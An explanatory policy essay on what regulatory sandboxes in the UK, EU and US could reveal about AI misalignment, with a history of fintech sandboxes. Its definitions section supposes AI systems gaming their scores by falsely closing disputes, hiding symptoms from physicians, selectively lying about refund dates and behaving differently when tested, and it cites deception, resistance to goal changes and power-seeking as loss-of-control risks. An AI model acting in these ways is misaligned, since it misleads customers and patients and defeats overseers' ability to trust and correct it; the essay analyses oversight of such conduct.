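# What regulators could learn about AI misalignment from supervised deployment sandboxes

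## What is a supervised deployment sandbox, and what would count as misalignment in one?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some of the usual rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016, for financial firms, and regulators have since used sandboxes in energy, telecoms, medicine and AI. By February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative had identified more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. In a supervised deployment sandbox, the product does its intended job for real or realistic users while the regulator observes.

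Most of these programmes exist to help products reach the market. Some scholars would rather judge them by what the regulator learns, and hope this will include lessons about misbehaving models. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) argues that sandboxes can help policymakers understand a technology before they write rules for it. It lists deception by large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, among the unanticipated behaviours that call for rigorous testing. Its case studies, from Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, concern how such programmes are designed, and the article does not test its expectation that sandboxes would help regulators understand deception.

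### From application to exit report

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called AI Airlock, and its second round followed roughly the usual sequence. Applications opened in June 2025 for three weeks. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 organisations applied, about three quarters of them small or very small firms. Officials checked the applicants against eligibility criteria, interviewed a shortlist and accepted seven. Each applicant had to name the regulatory difficulty it wanted to explore, so the firms partly chose the questions.

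Participants and MHRA technical staff then wrote the test plans together over the winter. Three of the seven participants tested their products for about five months and spent about another month on analysis. The other four took part only in workshops, where clinicians, regulators and patient representatives discussed invented scenarios. The MHRA helped frame the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the participants ran every test outside the workshops and did the analysis (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, 2026, first page).

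One sandbox participant, TORTUS, makes software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. It used a shadow run, in which a test version processes live inputs but its outputs have no effect on users, so no patient's care depended on the results. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme goes further by testing AI systems with real customers. Each group of firms tests for about six months.

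Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the firm and the regulator first identify the system's key risks, then check whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address them. The firm runs the system live only after these steps, and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it is less likely to reveal unexpected problems, because a risk that nobody raised at the start has no metric.

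The last step is the exit report, which records what the firm tested and found. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, divide the European Union's version of the process into 29 activities, from an initial helpdesk to monitoring after the firm has left. There, the authority coordinates the exit report with the participant, who may later use it as evidence of compliance. In the Airlock, each participant wrote its own case study and the MHRA drew the seven together. The FCA (2026) now expects to publish an evaluation report on its whole pilot in the first quarter of 2027. In all three, the firm helps produce the raw account of its own trial.

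### Relaxed rules, guidance and test environments

The word "sandbox" covers programmes from which a regulator would learn quite different things. Some relax the law, such as Utah's, which dates from 2024 and allows the state to temporarily suspend or waive rules on professional licensing, scope of practice and remote prescribing (HLTH, 2026). The state has used it to let a health technology company, Doctronic, test an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not issue new prescriptions or handle controlled drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* provides for regular data reports to the state.

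Doctronic must qualify for less supervision in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes a first phase in which a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two the review comes soon afterwards, and in phase three clinicians check only a random sample. For another firm, Legion, the department set minimum agreement rates. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. On the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards, agreement must exceed 99%.

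Other programmes leave the law unchanged and advise participants on how to comply with it. The main benefit to participants is what *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls a "free regulatory steer". The Airlock works this way. The EU's sandboxes mostly do too, although EU participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are also exempt from administrative fines. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that they remain liable for damage to third parties. Advisory programmes can overlap with those that relax rules. For example, the FCA can grant waivers in AI Live Testing where it thinks they are appropriate.

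Technical test environments have no live users. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, for example, gives firms computing power, synthetic data and technical support while they are still experimenting. Buscemi and colleagues argue that such facilities should be kept distinct from regulatory sandboxes, because a technical environment can operate without formal legal supervision. The OECD classes the FCA's sandbox as a hybrid, in which a regulator provides the infrastructure. A test environment lets testers run the same conversation a thousand times with small changes, but it can't show how a system treats customers with real needs, such as someone who wants a refund.

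### Developers and deployers

An AI product often involves two companies. The developer trains the underlying model, and the deployer builds it into a product and offers it to users. One company can do both, but the sandbox participant is usually a deployer. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group for AI Live Testing, and Barclays, Experian and UBS joined the second. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot involved 17 deployers from nine countries. Official terms don't follow this distinction, since the MHRA calls its participants "developers" and the EU's AI Act uses the term "providers".

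The difference matters because the deployer and the developer hold different evidence. A deployer has the instructions it wrote for the model, the transcripts and the complaints. It normally knows little about how the developer trained the model, what that training rewarded or what the developer's own tests showed. It may not control when the model changes. Airlock participants told the MHRA that third-party models can change what a product does in ways that are hard to trace to a specific update.

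Suppose a bank's chatbot starts misleading customers about fees. The cause might be the bank's instructions, the model's training or both. The bank can rewrite its instructions and see whether the behaviour stops. If it doesn't, the model's developer is best placed to explain why, but is probably not in the sandbox. Even a developer that studies the model for months may never see this bank's customers, tools and sales targets.

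### Misalignment and the failures that resemble it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. It gives a mild example of a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, overlooking that the car has to go too, and a worrying example of a model that lies to advance a deeper goal.

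That definition is too broad to be much use to a regulator, because nearly any software fault fits it. A more helpful, narrower definition is that a misaligned system pursues something other than what its developer, deployer or user intended, as distinct from failing at the intended task. The lie still counts as misalignment under this definition, but the car-wash advice becomes an ordinary error, grouped with the conventional harms that regulators already look for in software, such as inaccuracy, bias, privacy breaches, poor security and mis-selling.

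A system is "pursuing" a result if its behaviour keeps tending towards that result and changes when the route to it changes. This need not imply anything about an inner life. Systematic behaviour alone isn't enough. A biased triage tool may underrate the same group of patients every day, but it will do so whether or not its score improves.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or judged by without doing what the measure is meant to track. For example, a deployer might judge a customer-service agent by the share of conversations it closes without a human stepping in. The agent could learn to mark unresolved disputes as resolved, or to make reaching a human so tedious that people give up. To customers, this would look like ordinary incompetence. But it would raise the agent's score, whereas incompetence would lower it, so the agent would appear successful in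 a trial that tracked only that score.

The clinical version is subtler. Imagine a prescription-renewal system rewarded for how often physicians agree with it. It could raise its score by getting better at judging renewals, or by leaving an awkward symptom out of the summary the physician reads. (Nothing in Utah's published account suggests that either firm's system does this.)

Deception is behaviour by a model that systematically causes false beliefs in people and serves some end. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the refund period ended yesterday, when in fact a week remains. If the chatbot had retrieved last year's policy, this is an honest mistake and doesn't count as deception. But if it had retrieved the current policy, and gives the right date to people who are merely curious and the wrong date to people who want their money back, that is a strong sign of deception that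 serves to reduce refunds. The false sentence is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only that one transcript can't tell them apart. The shop may also have told the chatbot to mislead people. In that case the model is doing what its deployer intended, and the regulator has a familiar case of mis-selling by a firm.

The word "drift" is especially confusing because people use it for three separate things. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, over a long task, from the goal it was given. An agent might start out trying to settle a billing dispute fairly but, after forty emails and account checks, be trying only to collect the money. Identifying goal drift requires comparing the agent's later conduct with its original instruction.

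Scope drift occurs when a product performs functions outside its declared purpose. TORTUS's note-taker would do this if it began suggesting diagnoses nobody had voiced. According to the MHRA case study, the cause could be a shift in the model's behaviour, a change in how clinicians use the product or the deliberate addition of features, so a regulator's finding of scope drift doesn't establish why it happened. A note-taker that invents a diagnosis by mistake is outside its scope even though it isn't pursuing a goal. The billing agent, by contrast, could stop taking fairness into account while performing only functions its deployer had declared.

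Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives, which can lower its accuracy. For example, a cancer-detection system might start missing tumours after a hospital buys a new slide scanner that produces slightly different images. The system is still attempting the same task. Regulators of medical software know this problem well, so when performance declines over a long trial, they may assume data drift is the cause without investigating other explanations.

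### Four conditions for learning

A regulator can learn about misalignment from a sandbox only if the misaligned behaviour occurs during the trial. Goal drift can't appear in a product that answers one question at a time, and a rare behaviour may not appear in 250 prescription renewals. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

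The behaviour must also leave the right kind of record. A transcript preserves the false refund date but does not show which policy document the chatbot had retrieved, and without that nobody can tell whether the chatbot lied or made a mistake.

Someone then has to recognise the behaviour as misalignment. Doctronic's reports to Utah grade disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians by medical risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The scale wasn't designed to sort disagreements by cause, so a deceptive summary and an innocent mistake could receive the same grade.

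Finally, the finding must reach the regulator. When the firm runs the trial, it usually sees the evidence first and may have commercial reasons to describe an odd episode as a glitch. Under the FCA's terms, the regulator "may ask" firms to share monitoring information, which is weaker than routinely receiving the logs.

Each condition depends on the ones before it. If a potential instance of misalignment had a 50% chance of meeting each of the four conditions in turn, the regulator would hear about one in sixteen. These odds are invented, and the real ones will vary a great deal between products. A larger trial won't necessarily fix a poor design, because instances tend to be missed for a shared reason, such as logs that omit the retrieved documents for every customer.

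## What do the rules tell sandboxes to look for?

The EU's AI Act obliges every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, so it will probably shape more trials than any other text. Supervisors of those sandboxes must identify risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and help firms meet the Act's requirements, but nothing in the Act directs them to look for misalignment. The Act covers loss of control over AI in separate rules for the developers of the most capable models.

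The split arises partly because the Act regulates AI as a matter of product safety, an approach that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out. A product-safety inspector checks whether a product could hurt someone and whether its maker has prevented this. The inspector doesn't have to ask what an ordinary product, such as a toaster, is trying to achieve, because it has no goals of its own.

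### The aims, risks and powers in the AI Act

Article 57 of the Act, in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu (*Art. 57 AI Act*), sets five objectives for sandboxes: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, evidence-based regulatory learning, and faster access to the EU market. Only regulatory learning concerns what the authority finds out, and the article doesn't specify what the authority should look for.

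The supervisory duty is more specific, requiring authorities to provide guidance, supervision and support to identify risks, "in particular to fundamental rights, health and safety". They must also consider how well the firm's safeguards work in relation to the Act's requirements. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supervisor who works through that list will mostly find conventional harms.

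*Article 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has a similar emphasis. It calls for sandboxes to help develop tools for testing AI systems, and lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as examples of what those tools might assess. An accuracy test would catch the shop chatbot's wrong refund date, but wouldn't show whether the chatbot was mistaken or lying. Robustness tests check whether a system still performs well despite errors and unusual inputs, so a model that consistently deceives people might do well on them.

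The firm must mitigate any significant risk the authority finds. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the trial, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Suppose the shop adds a filter that corrects the chatbot's refund dates before customers see them. The trial continues, the AI Office receives no suspension notice, and nobody has had to establish why the model misled people.

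The exemption from fines for participants who act in good faith should make them more willing to report odd behaviour. For laws other than the AI Act, however, Article 57 gives this protection only where the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and provided guidance. Misleading customers about refunds may well break consumer law, so unless the consumer authority is taking part, a firm that reports its chatbot's deception could be supplying evidence against itself.

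### Sandbox plans and exit reports

The Commission adopted more detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Its draft from the previous December, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), set out what the authority and the firm must agree before a trial:

- details of the applicant and the AI system;
- a timeline with an end date;
- the firm's objectives and the scope of the activities;
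- the legal requirements under examination;
- whether the system processes personal data;
- safeguards and a procedure for handling serious incidents, where the likely risks call for them;
- a plan for any testing in real-world conditions.

The regulation's final recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, describe the sandbox plan in much the same way as the earlier text, though details may have changed before adoption. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the recitals, the plan should cover participants' needs and objectives, risk management safeguards and the support that authorities will give. None of these items requires the firm to state what its system has been optimised to do, or what behaviour would suggest that it was pursuing something else. The safeguards and incident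 procedure depend on someone having judged the risk likely in advance.

The exit report has a similar gap. The draft requires the authority to describe the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them, record any serious incidents, and add lessons others could reuse. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If a prescription system omitted a symptom from its summary to win a physician's approval, and the physician happened to notice, that would be among the most informative events of the trial. But it probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, because nobody was hurt.

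The authority could still include the episode under lessons learned. The draft also lets it request further information from participants when supervision requires it, so it would have the power to investigate but no prompt to do so.

Standard templates may affect what sandboxes look for more than the articles do. Under the draft, authorities were to take into account templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states. The adopted recitals are firmer, in that authorities should apply the templates and adjust them only where "strictly necessary and duly justified". This is meant to stop the 27 member states from running different schemes. But if the templates have no question about misaligned behaviour, an official who wants to add one will have to justify the extra work.

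The adopted recitals leave room for broader learning, since they describe sandboxes as a way to improve authorities' understanding of the "emerging risks" of AI use. Deception by AI agents is very likely one of those risks. But recitals only guide interpretation and don't create duties themselves.

National authorities must also send annual reports to the AI Office and the Board and publish at least an abstract. These reports cover incidents, lessons learnt and possible revisions to the Act. Exit reports are closer to the evidence, but the Commission and the Board may read one only if the participant agrees, and it can be published only if both the participant and the authority explicitly agree.

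The EU's latest text on sandboxes adds little on how to detect misalignment. On 4 December 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, announced a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that it calls for procedures to end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) reads the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from finding out how models misbehave.

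### Limits on time and personal data

Firms can also test high-risk systems on the public without joining a sandbox. *Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six after notifying the authority. In countries that allow tacit approval, a firm could therefore test a system on the public for a year under a plan no official had commented on.

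Sandboxes have no fixed time limit. Article 58 requires a duration that suits the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. Under the Commission's draft, the authority and the firm could agree an extension up to 30 days before the planned end. These rules don't stop an authority from arranging a long trial to look for behaviour that appears slowly, though a firm eager to reach the market might not volunteer for one.

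The rules on personal data may be a tighter constraint. Article 59 lets participants reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest, in fields such as healthcare. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, noted in its March 2026 comments on the draft regulation that the Act has no equivalent provision for other systems in a sandbox. The makers of those systems need a valid basis under ordinary data protection law.

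Even where Article 59 applies, the processing must not lead to measures or decisions affecting the people whose data is used, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. A shadow run could meet this condition, but a live trial in which the system decides who gets an appointment could not, so the supervisor wouldn't see how the system behaves when its answers have consequences. Participants must also delete the data when they leave the sandbox or when its retention period ends. If researchers later describe a new form of deception, nobody will be able to search those records for earlier cases.

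### Where EU law addresses loss of control

The separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. A recital lists unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention.

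The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking.

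The EU's GPAI Code of Practice, which applies to developers, lists most of what a misalignment researcher would want a supervisor to look for. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires each signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The draft rules on sandbox plans contain no comparable requirement to make anyone responsible for loss of control.

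These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission is already using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. The Commission also wants information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

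A sandbox could provide some of that verification, because an authority could watch a model at work in an actual product. But national sandbox authorities supervise the product, while the AI Office supervises the model. If a bank's chatbot starts deceiving customers, the national authority has access to the transcripts, and the AI Office can demand the developer's safety evaluations. If the national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Act lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information, but someone first has to suspect that the model is the problem.

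### Could an EU-level sandbox join the two?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, created a possible meeting point. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Its best-known change for sandboxes moved the deadline for member states to have theirs running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The delay was hardly surprising, since only Spain had a working sandbox by August 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox at EU level.

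That sandbox would be open to systems covered by Article 75(1), mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. The participant's staff could therefore trace a strange answer back through the product's instructions to the model's training. The AI Office would already be supervising how the company handles systemic risk. The Office would also write the exit report, so it wouldn't need the participant's permission to read it.

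EDPS had suggested adding sandboxes that focus on a technology, and an EU-level sandbox for systems built on general-purpose models would nearly be one. In its March comments, it warned that sandboxes organised only by economic sector may observe "only the surface manifestation of a risk" and miss the structural causes. Its examples were bias and hallucination in large language models, which turn up in many sectors at once. The same reasoning applies to deception. A hospital sandbox and a bank sandbox could each record a few puzzling errors from the same model, too few for either to see a pattern.

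The AI Office is allowed but not required to set up this sandbox. It must give priority to small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger "small mid-caps", few of which can afford to train a model that falls under the systemic-risk rules. The bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model would normally still go to a national sandbox, and most products in the trials described so far were probably also built on another company's model. Sandboxes also test systems before they reach the market, but the underlying model may already be running in hundreds of other products.

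The scope of the protection from fines is also unclear. Article 57 exempts infringements of "this Regulation" from fines, and the same regulation contains the duties on general-purpose models. A developer might therefore argue that an episode of deception in the sandbox couldn't lead to a fine over its handling of systemic risk. The AI Office would probably reply that its guidance concerned the product and not the model. The Office could avoid this dispute by settling the point in the sandbox's terms, preferably in a way that rewards disclosure.

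Without another amendment, the AI Office could ask participants in its sandbox to test for the behaviours in the Code of Practice and compare the results with predictions from the developer's own safety evaluations. If a model that seemed honest in the developer's tests misled customers in the sandbox, the AI Office would learn that the model can mislead customers and that the developer's tests missed this.

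### Sandboxes in American law

The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, instead treats existing regulation as the main obstacle to AI. It would let firms apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal rules. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could bring the total to ten. Applicants would have to explain how they would handle risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices.

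The last category would include the chatbot's false refund date, but it wouldn't separate an honest mistake from a strategic lie, because under US consumer law a practice can be deceptive without anyone intending to deceive. The bill's reports to Congress would also concentrate on the rules, such as how often agencies had waived them, so legislators would learn more about which regulations firms could do without than about how the systems behaved.

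Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act gives more weight to learning. It set up a "learning laboratory" to study AI's risks, benefits and policy implications and to recommend legislation. Participants can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, the type of contract under which Doctronic renews prescriptions. Agreements run for up to 12 months and can be extended once for the same length. They specify safeguards, limits on use and the legal relief granted. The state's AI office also publishes a learning agenda of the policy questions it wants to investigate.

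In Utah, participants must immediately report incidents that result in consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data, all of which are conventional harms. But an agreement can impose further reporting duties, and the state's AI office could add misalignment to its learning agenda now. Utah therefore has perhaps the easiest route to using a sandbox to look for misalignment, because the office and a participant can write it into their agreement.

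### Is "health, safety and fundamental rights" broad enough?

A defender of the EU rules could reply that they already cover misalignment. The words "in particular" leave the list of risks open. A system that hides symptoms from doctors endangers health whatever the reason, and one that misleads job applicants may infringe their rights. Makers of high-risk systems must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and deception would be hard to call unforeseeable after years of published research on deceptive models. The Act's requirements on human oversight mention detecting anomalies and unexpected performance. The Act also bans some purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the ban still applies during testing outside a sandbox under Article 60.

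This seems right as a reading of the law, so the claim that the texts exclude misalignment is too strong. An authority would be acting within its powers if it spent a whole trial looking for deception in a medical assistant, and the firm would struggle to argue otherwise.

The broad reading is a less useful guide to what supervisors will do. It covers misaligned behaviour only once that behaviour threatens someone, but much of the useful evidence would come earlier. Suppose a customer-service agent wrongly marks disputes as resolved, and the firm's staff catch and reopen every one. The customers lose nothing, so there may be no significant risk to report, but a regulator would want to know that the agent had found this way of raising its score. A list based on harms also gives officials no reason to separate deception from error when both lead to the same complaint.

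The EU's Code of Practice names deception and resistance to control as things developers should look for, but sandbox officials have no such list. They also have limited time, a standard template and an instruction in Article 57 to use their discretion to support innovation, so most will presumably investigate what the template covers.

The forms are fairly easy to change because the Board can update its templates in light of practical experience and technological developments without going back to the European Parliament. Adding three questions would help considerably: what measure the system is trained or judged by, whether anyone saw it raise that measure in an unintended way, and what evidence would distinguish a deceptive statement from one that is merely false. The firm would have to answer the last question before the trial, while it could still change what its logs record.

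## What did fintech sandboxes teach regulators?

Financial regulators have run sandboxes since 2016, so they have the longest record of what can be learned from supervised trials. They learned a lot about their own rules and something about risks they already recognised. The record contains very little about products failing in ways nobody expected, partly because the main evaluations measured other outcomes, such as how much money participants raised.

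### How the FCA ran its trials

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the proposal behind the first programme, listed four expected benefits: a faster and perhaps cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, more products tested, and consumer safeguards built in from the start. The first three mainly help firms. The fourth helps customers, but adding safeguards is different from finding out which harms customers need protection from.

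At first the FCA admitted two cohorts of firms a year and gave each six months to test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to test. Firms have been able to apply at any time since August 2021, according to *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022). Trials still normally last around six months, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

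The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* promised a "strict limit" on the size of each test but gave no general number. A firm needed enough customers to produce "statistically relevant data" but few enough to keep the risk manageable. The sample size needed depends on the question. A test with a few hundred customers may show whether people like a savings app without revealing a rare fault.

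Ordinary customers kept their usual rights to complain to the firm, go to the financial ombudsman and claim compensation if the firm failed. Every firm needed a plan for shutting its test down safely. The FCA also added safeguards to suit each product. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of their home's value, so the FCA made it hold extra capital.

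In its 2015 proposal, the FCA also recognised that a trial could give misleading results. It considered testing only on customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial, but warned that their awareness of the test would distort the outcome and that cautious people would not take part. It preferred to agree protections case by case, and was willing to consider testing on customers without their knowledge if the safeguards were strong enough.

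### What the FCA found in the first year

The most detailed findings in the 2017 report concern digital currencies. One firm converted pounds into a digital currency and then into South African rand. Every transfer arrived within an hour, at rates between 5% and 50% better than the best alternative. The FCA also saw that such services were held back by unpredictable transfer times, volatile currencies, fees, the need for ready funds and a shortage of exchanges. These findings are useful, but a payments specialist could have predicted most of them.

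Automated financial advice, or robo-advice, was the product in these trials most similar to today's AI assistants. The 2015 proposal described human advisers reviewing an algorithm's advice before any money moved, so that the firm could learn how the algorithm performed "compared to human assessment". Several firms ran such trials. In one, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and could correct the software's recommendation before the customer received it. The firm could then use the corrections to change the algorithm. In another, customers received an automatic report with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

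The 2017 report gives no figures on how often advisers overruled the software, or why. Those figures would have been valuable, although advisers who check recommendations one at a time can miss a pattern across them. Suppose several funds would suit a customer, and the software always picks the one that earns the firm the highest fee. An adviser would approve every recommendation, because each fund is suitable. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations with what the firm earned from each.

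Perhaps the most surprising finding was that several participants, especially those working with digital currencies or payments, could not open bank accounts. The FCA was concerned by what looked like blanket refusals. It already knew that banks were turning away some types of customer, but the sandbox gave it a closer view because the refusals stopped firms from testing as planned.

The FCA's report measures success mostly by commercial progress. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40% had received investment. The FCA also recorded that every test had followed its standard safeguards, and that one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. It published no count of faults found in products, so readers can't tell whether the trials found few or the FCA left them out of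 the report.

### Fundraising as a measure of success

Independent researchers have also focused on funding. The best-known study is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) describes it as a comparison of UK firms' fundraising before and after they entered the sandbox. Entry was associated with a higher chance of raising money and an increase of about 15% in the average amount raised. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* cites what is apparently the same study and reports that sandbox firms were 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding, which suggests that the study also compared them with firms outside the sandbox.

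Hellmann and colleagues tried to determine whether the sandbox helped firms grow or the FCA simply admitted firms that were already stronger. From the 111 firms in the first five cohorts, they matched each start-up that had enough data with a randomly chosen fast-growing company of the same age and industry outside the sandbox. That left 38 pairs for the fundraising analysis. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8% for the others. But they did no better after entering than before (16.2% and 19.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that the FCA admitted stronger firms, although 38 pairs may be too few to detect a modest benefit from the sandbox.

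Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups entered an industry, and more of them raised money, in the year after a firm from that industry joined the sandbox. So the programme may have helped competition even if it did little for the participants.

For a regulator interested in risk, the outcome the studies measured matters more than their disagreement. If the robo-adviser in the earlier example steered customers towards expensive funds, investors might well like its revenue. The firm would raise capital and survive, and either study would count it as a success. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that raising capital is only one objective, and that their results don't necessarily show an overall improvement in welfare from sandboxes.

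The FCA's later evaluations have a similar emphasis. The FCA (2019) looked mainly at how well it had helped firms bring innovations to market, and at the results for those firms and their customers. The FCA (2026) has since estimated that about 71% of sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. It hasn't yet established how many still offer the product they tested.

### What regulators elsewhere learned

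The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), the widest survey of regulators' own experience, covers 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. Trials lasted from two weeks to two years. About half of the regulators surveyed said live testing had led them to change regulations. Around 85% said their sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were appropriate, and 73% said it had improved their understanding of fintech.

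These are regulators' opinions of their own programmes, so they may be generous, but concrete cases support them. In Malaysia, the central bank let a money-transfer firm called MoneyMatch verify new customers through video calls and facial recognition, although the rules had assumed an in-person meeting. The bank later drafted new rules for digital identity checks. Similarly, the FCA has recently used a sandbox cohort to see how its proposed requirements for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, would work in practice.

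Much of this learning didn't depend on live trials. Some officials told the World Bank that regulatory change came from talking openly with innovators, and most of those conversations took place outside the sandbox. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox. In three quarters of the applications it received, the firm withdrew or went ahead without a sandbox.

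The World Bank also found no recorded case, in any country, of a consumer complaining about a sandbox firm. The trials were small and had safeguards, so there may have been little to complain about. But people only complain about harm they notice, and a customer who received subtly biased advice would have no reason to complain. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after a test.

The survey's most useful example for AI comes from the United States, where the lender Upstart used machine learning to assess borrowers on information such as education and employment history. Regulators worried that the model would discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had the same loan applications assessed with traditional data and with Upstart's model. The model approved 27% more borrowers, at interest rates 16% lower. The World Bank concluded that the tests had eased the regulator's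 concern about bias.

The Bureau published those results in August 2019, a month before it created its formal sandbox programme, so the test shows what a regulator can learn from a well-chosen comparison even without a formal sandbox. The Bureau had asked the question that the test answered from the start, because lenders' duty not to discriminate was decades old.

### The case against sandboxes, and the defence

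Critics doubt that sandboxes are a good way to learn about risk. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 review of the first decade, Allen argues that they give regulators a skewed sample. Firms choose whether to apply, so regulators learn nothing about firms whose products already comply with the law or that claim the law doesn't cover them. If Hellmann and colleagues are right about selection, firms in the sandbox are also stronger than average and may fail less often than the rest of the market.

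Allen's second objection is that a regulator can become a "cheerleader" for a firm it has picked and helped through a trial. The regulator also gets most of its information from the firm. It may then be reluctant to share bad news with other agencies. Sharing across borders has proved hard in any case. When an international network of regulators invited firms to test in several countries at once, 38 applied and only two reached live testing.

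Small trials also can't show what happens when everyone uses a product. The FCA limited their scale to avoid endangering the financial system, which was prudent but ruled out learning about system-wide risk. For example, prices may collapse if five million people follow an investment assistant's advice to sell on the same morning, but a trial with five hundred users wouldn't reveal this because their sales wouldn't move the market.

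The best evidence on what regulators notice comes from Canada, where securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to oversee cryptoasset trading platforms. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) found that this approach had reduced the most serious risk to customers, which was that a platform's managers would steal or lose their assets, as had happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019. But the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had done enough harm to attract public attention.

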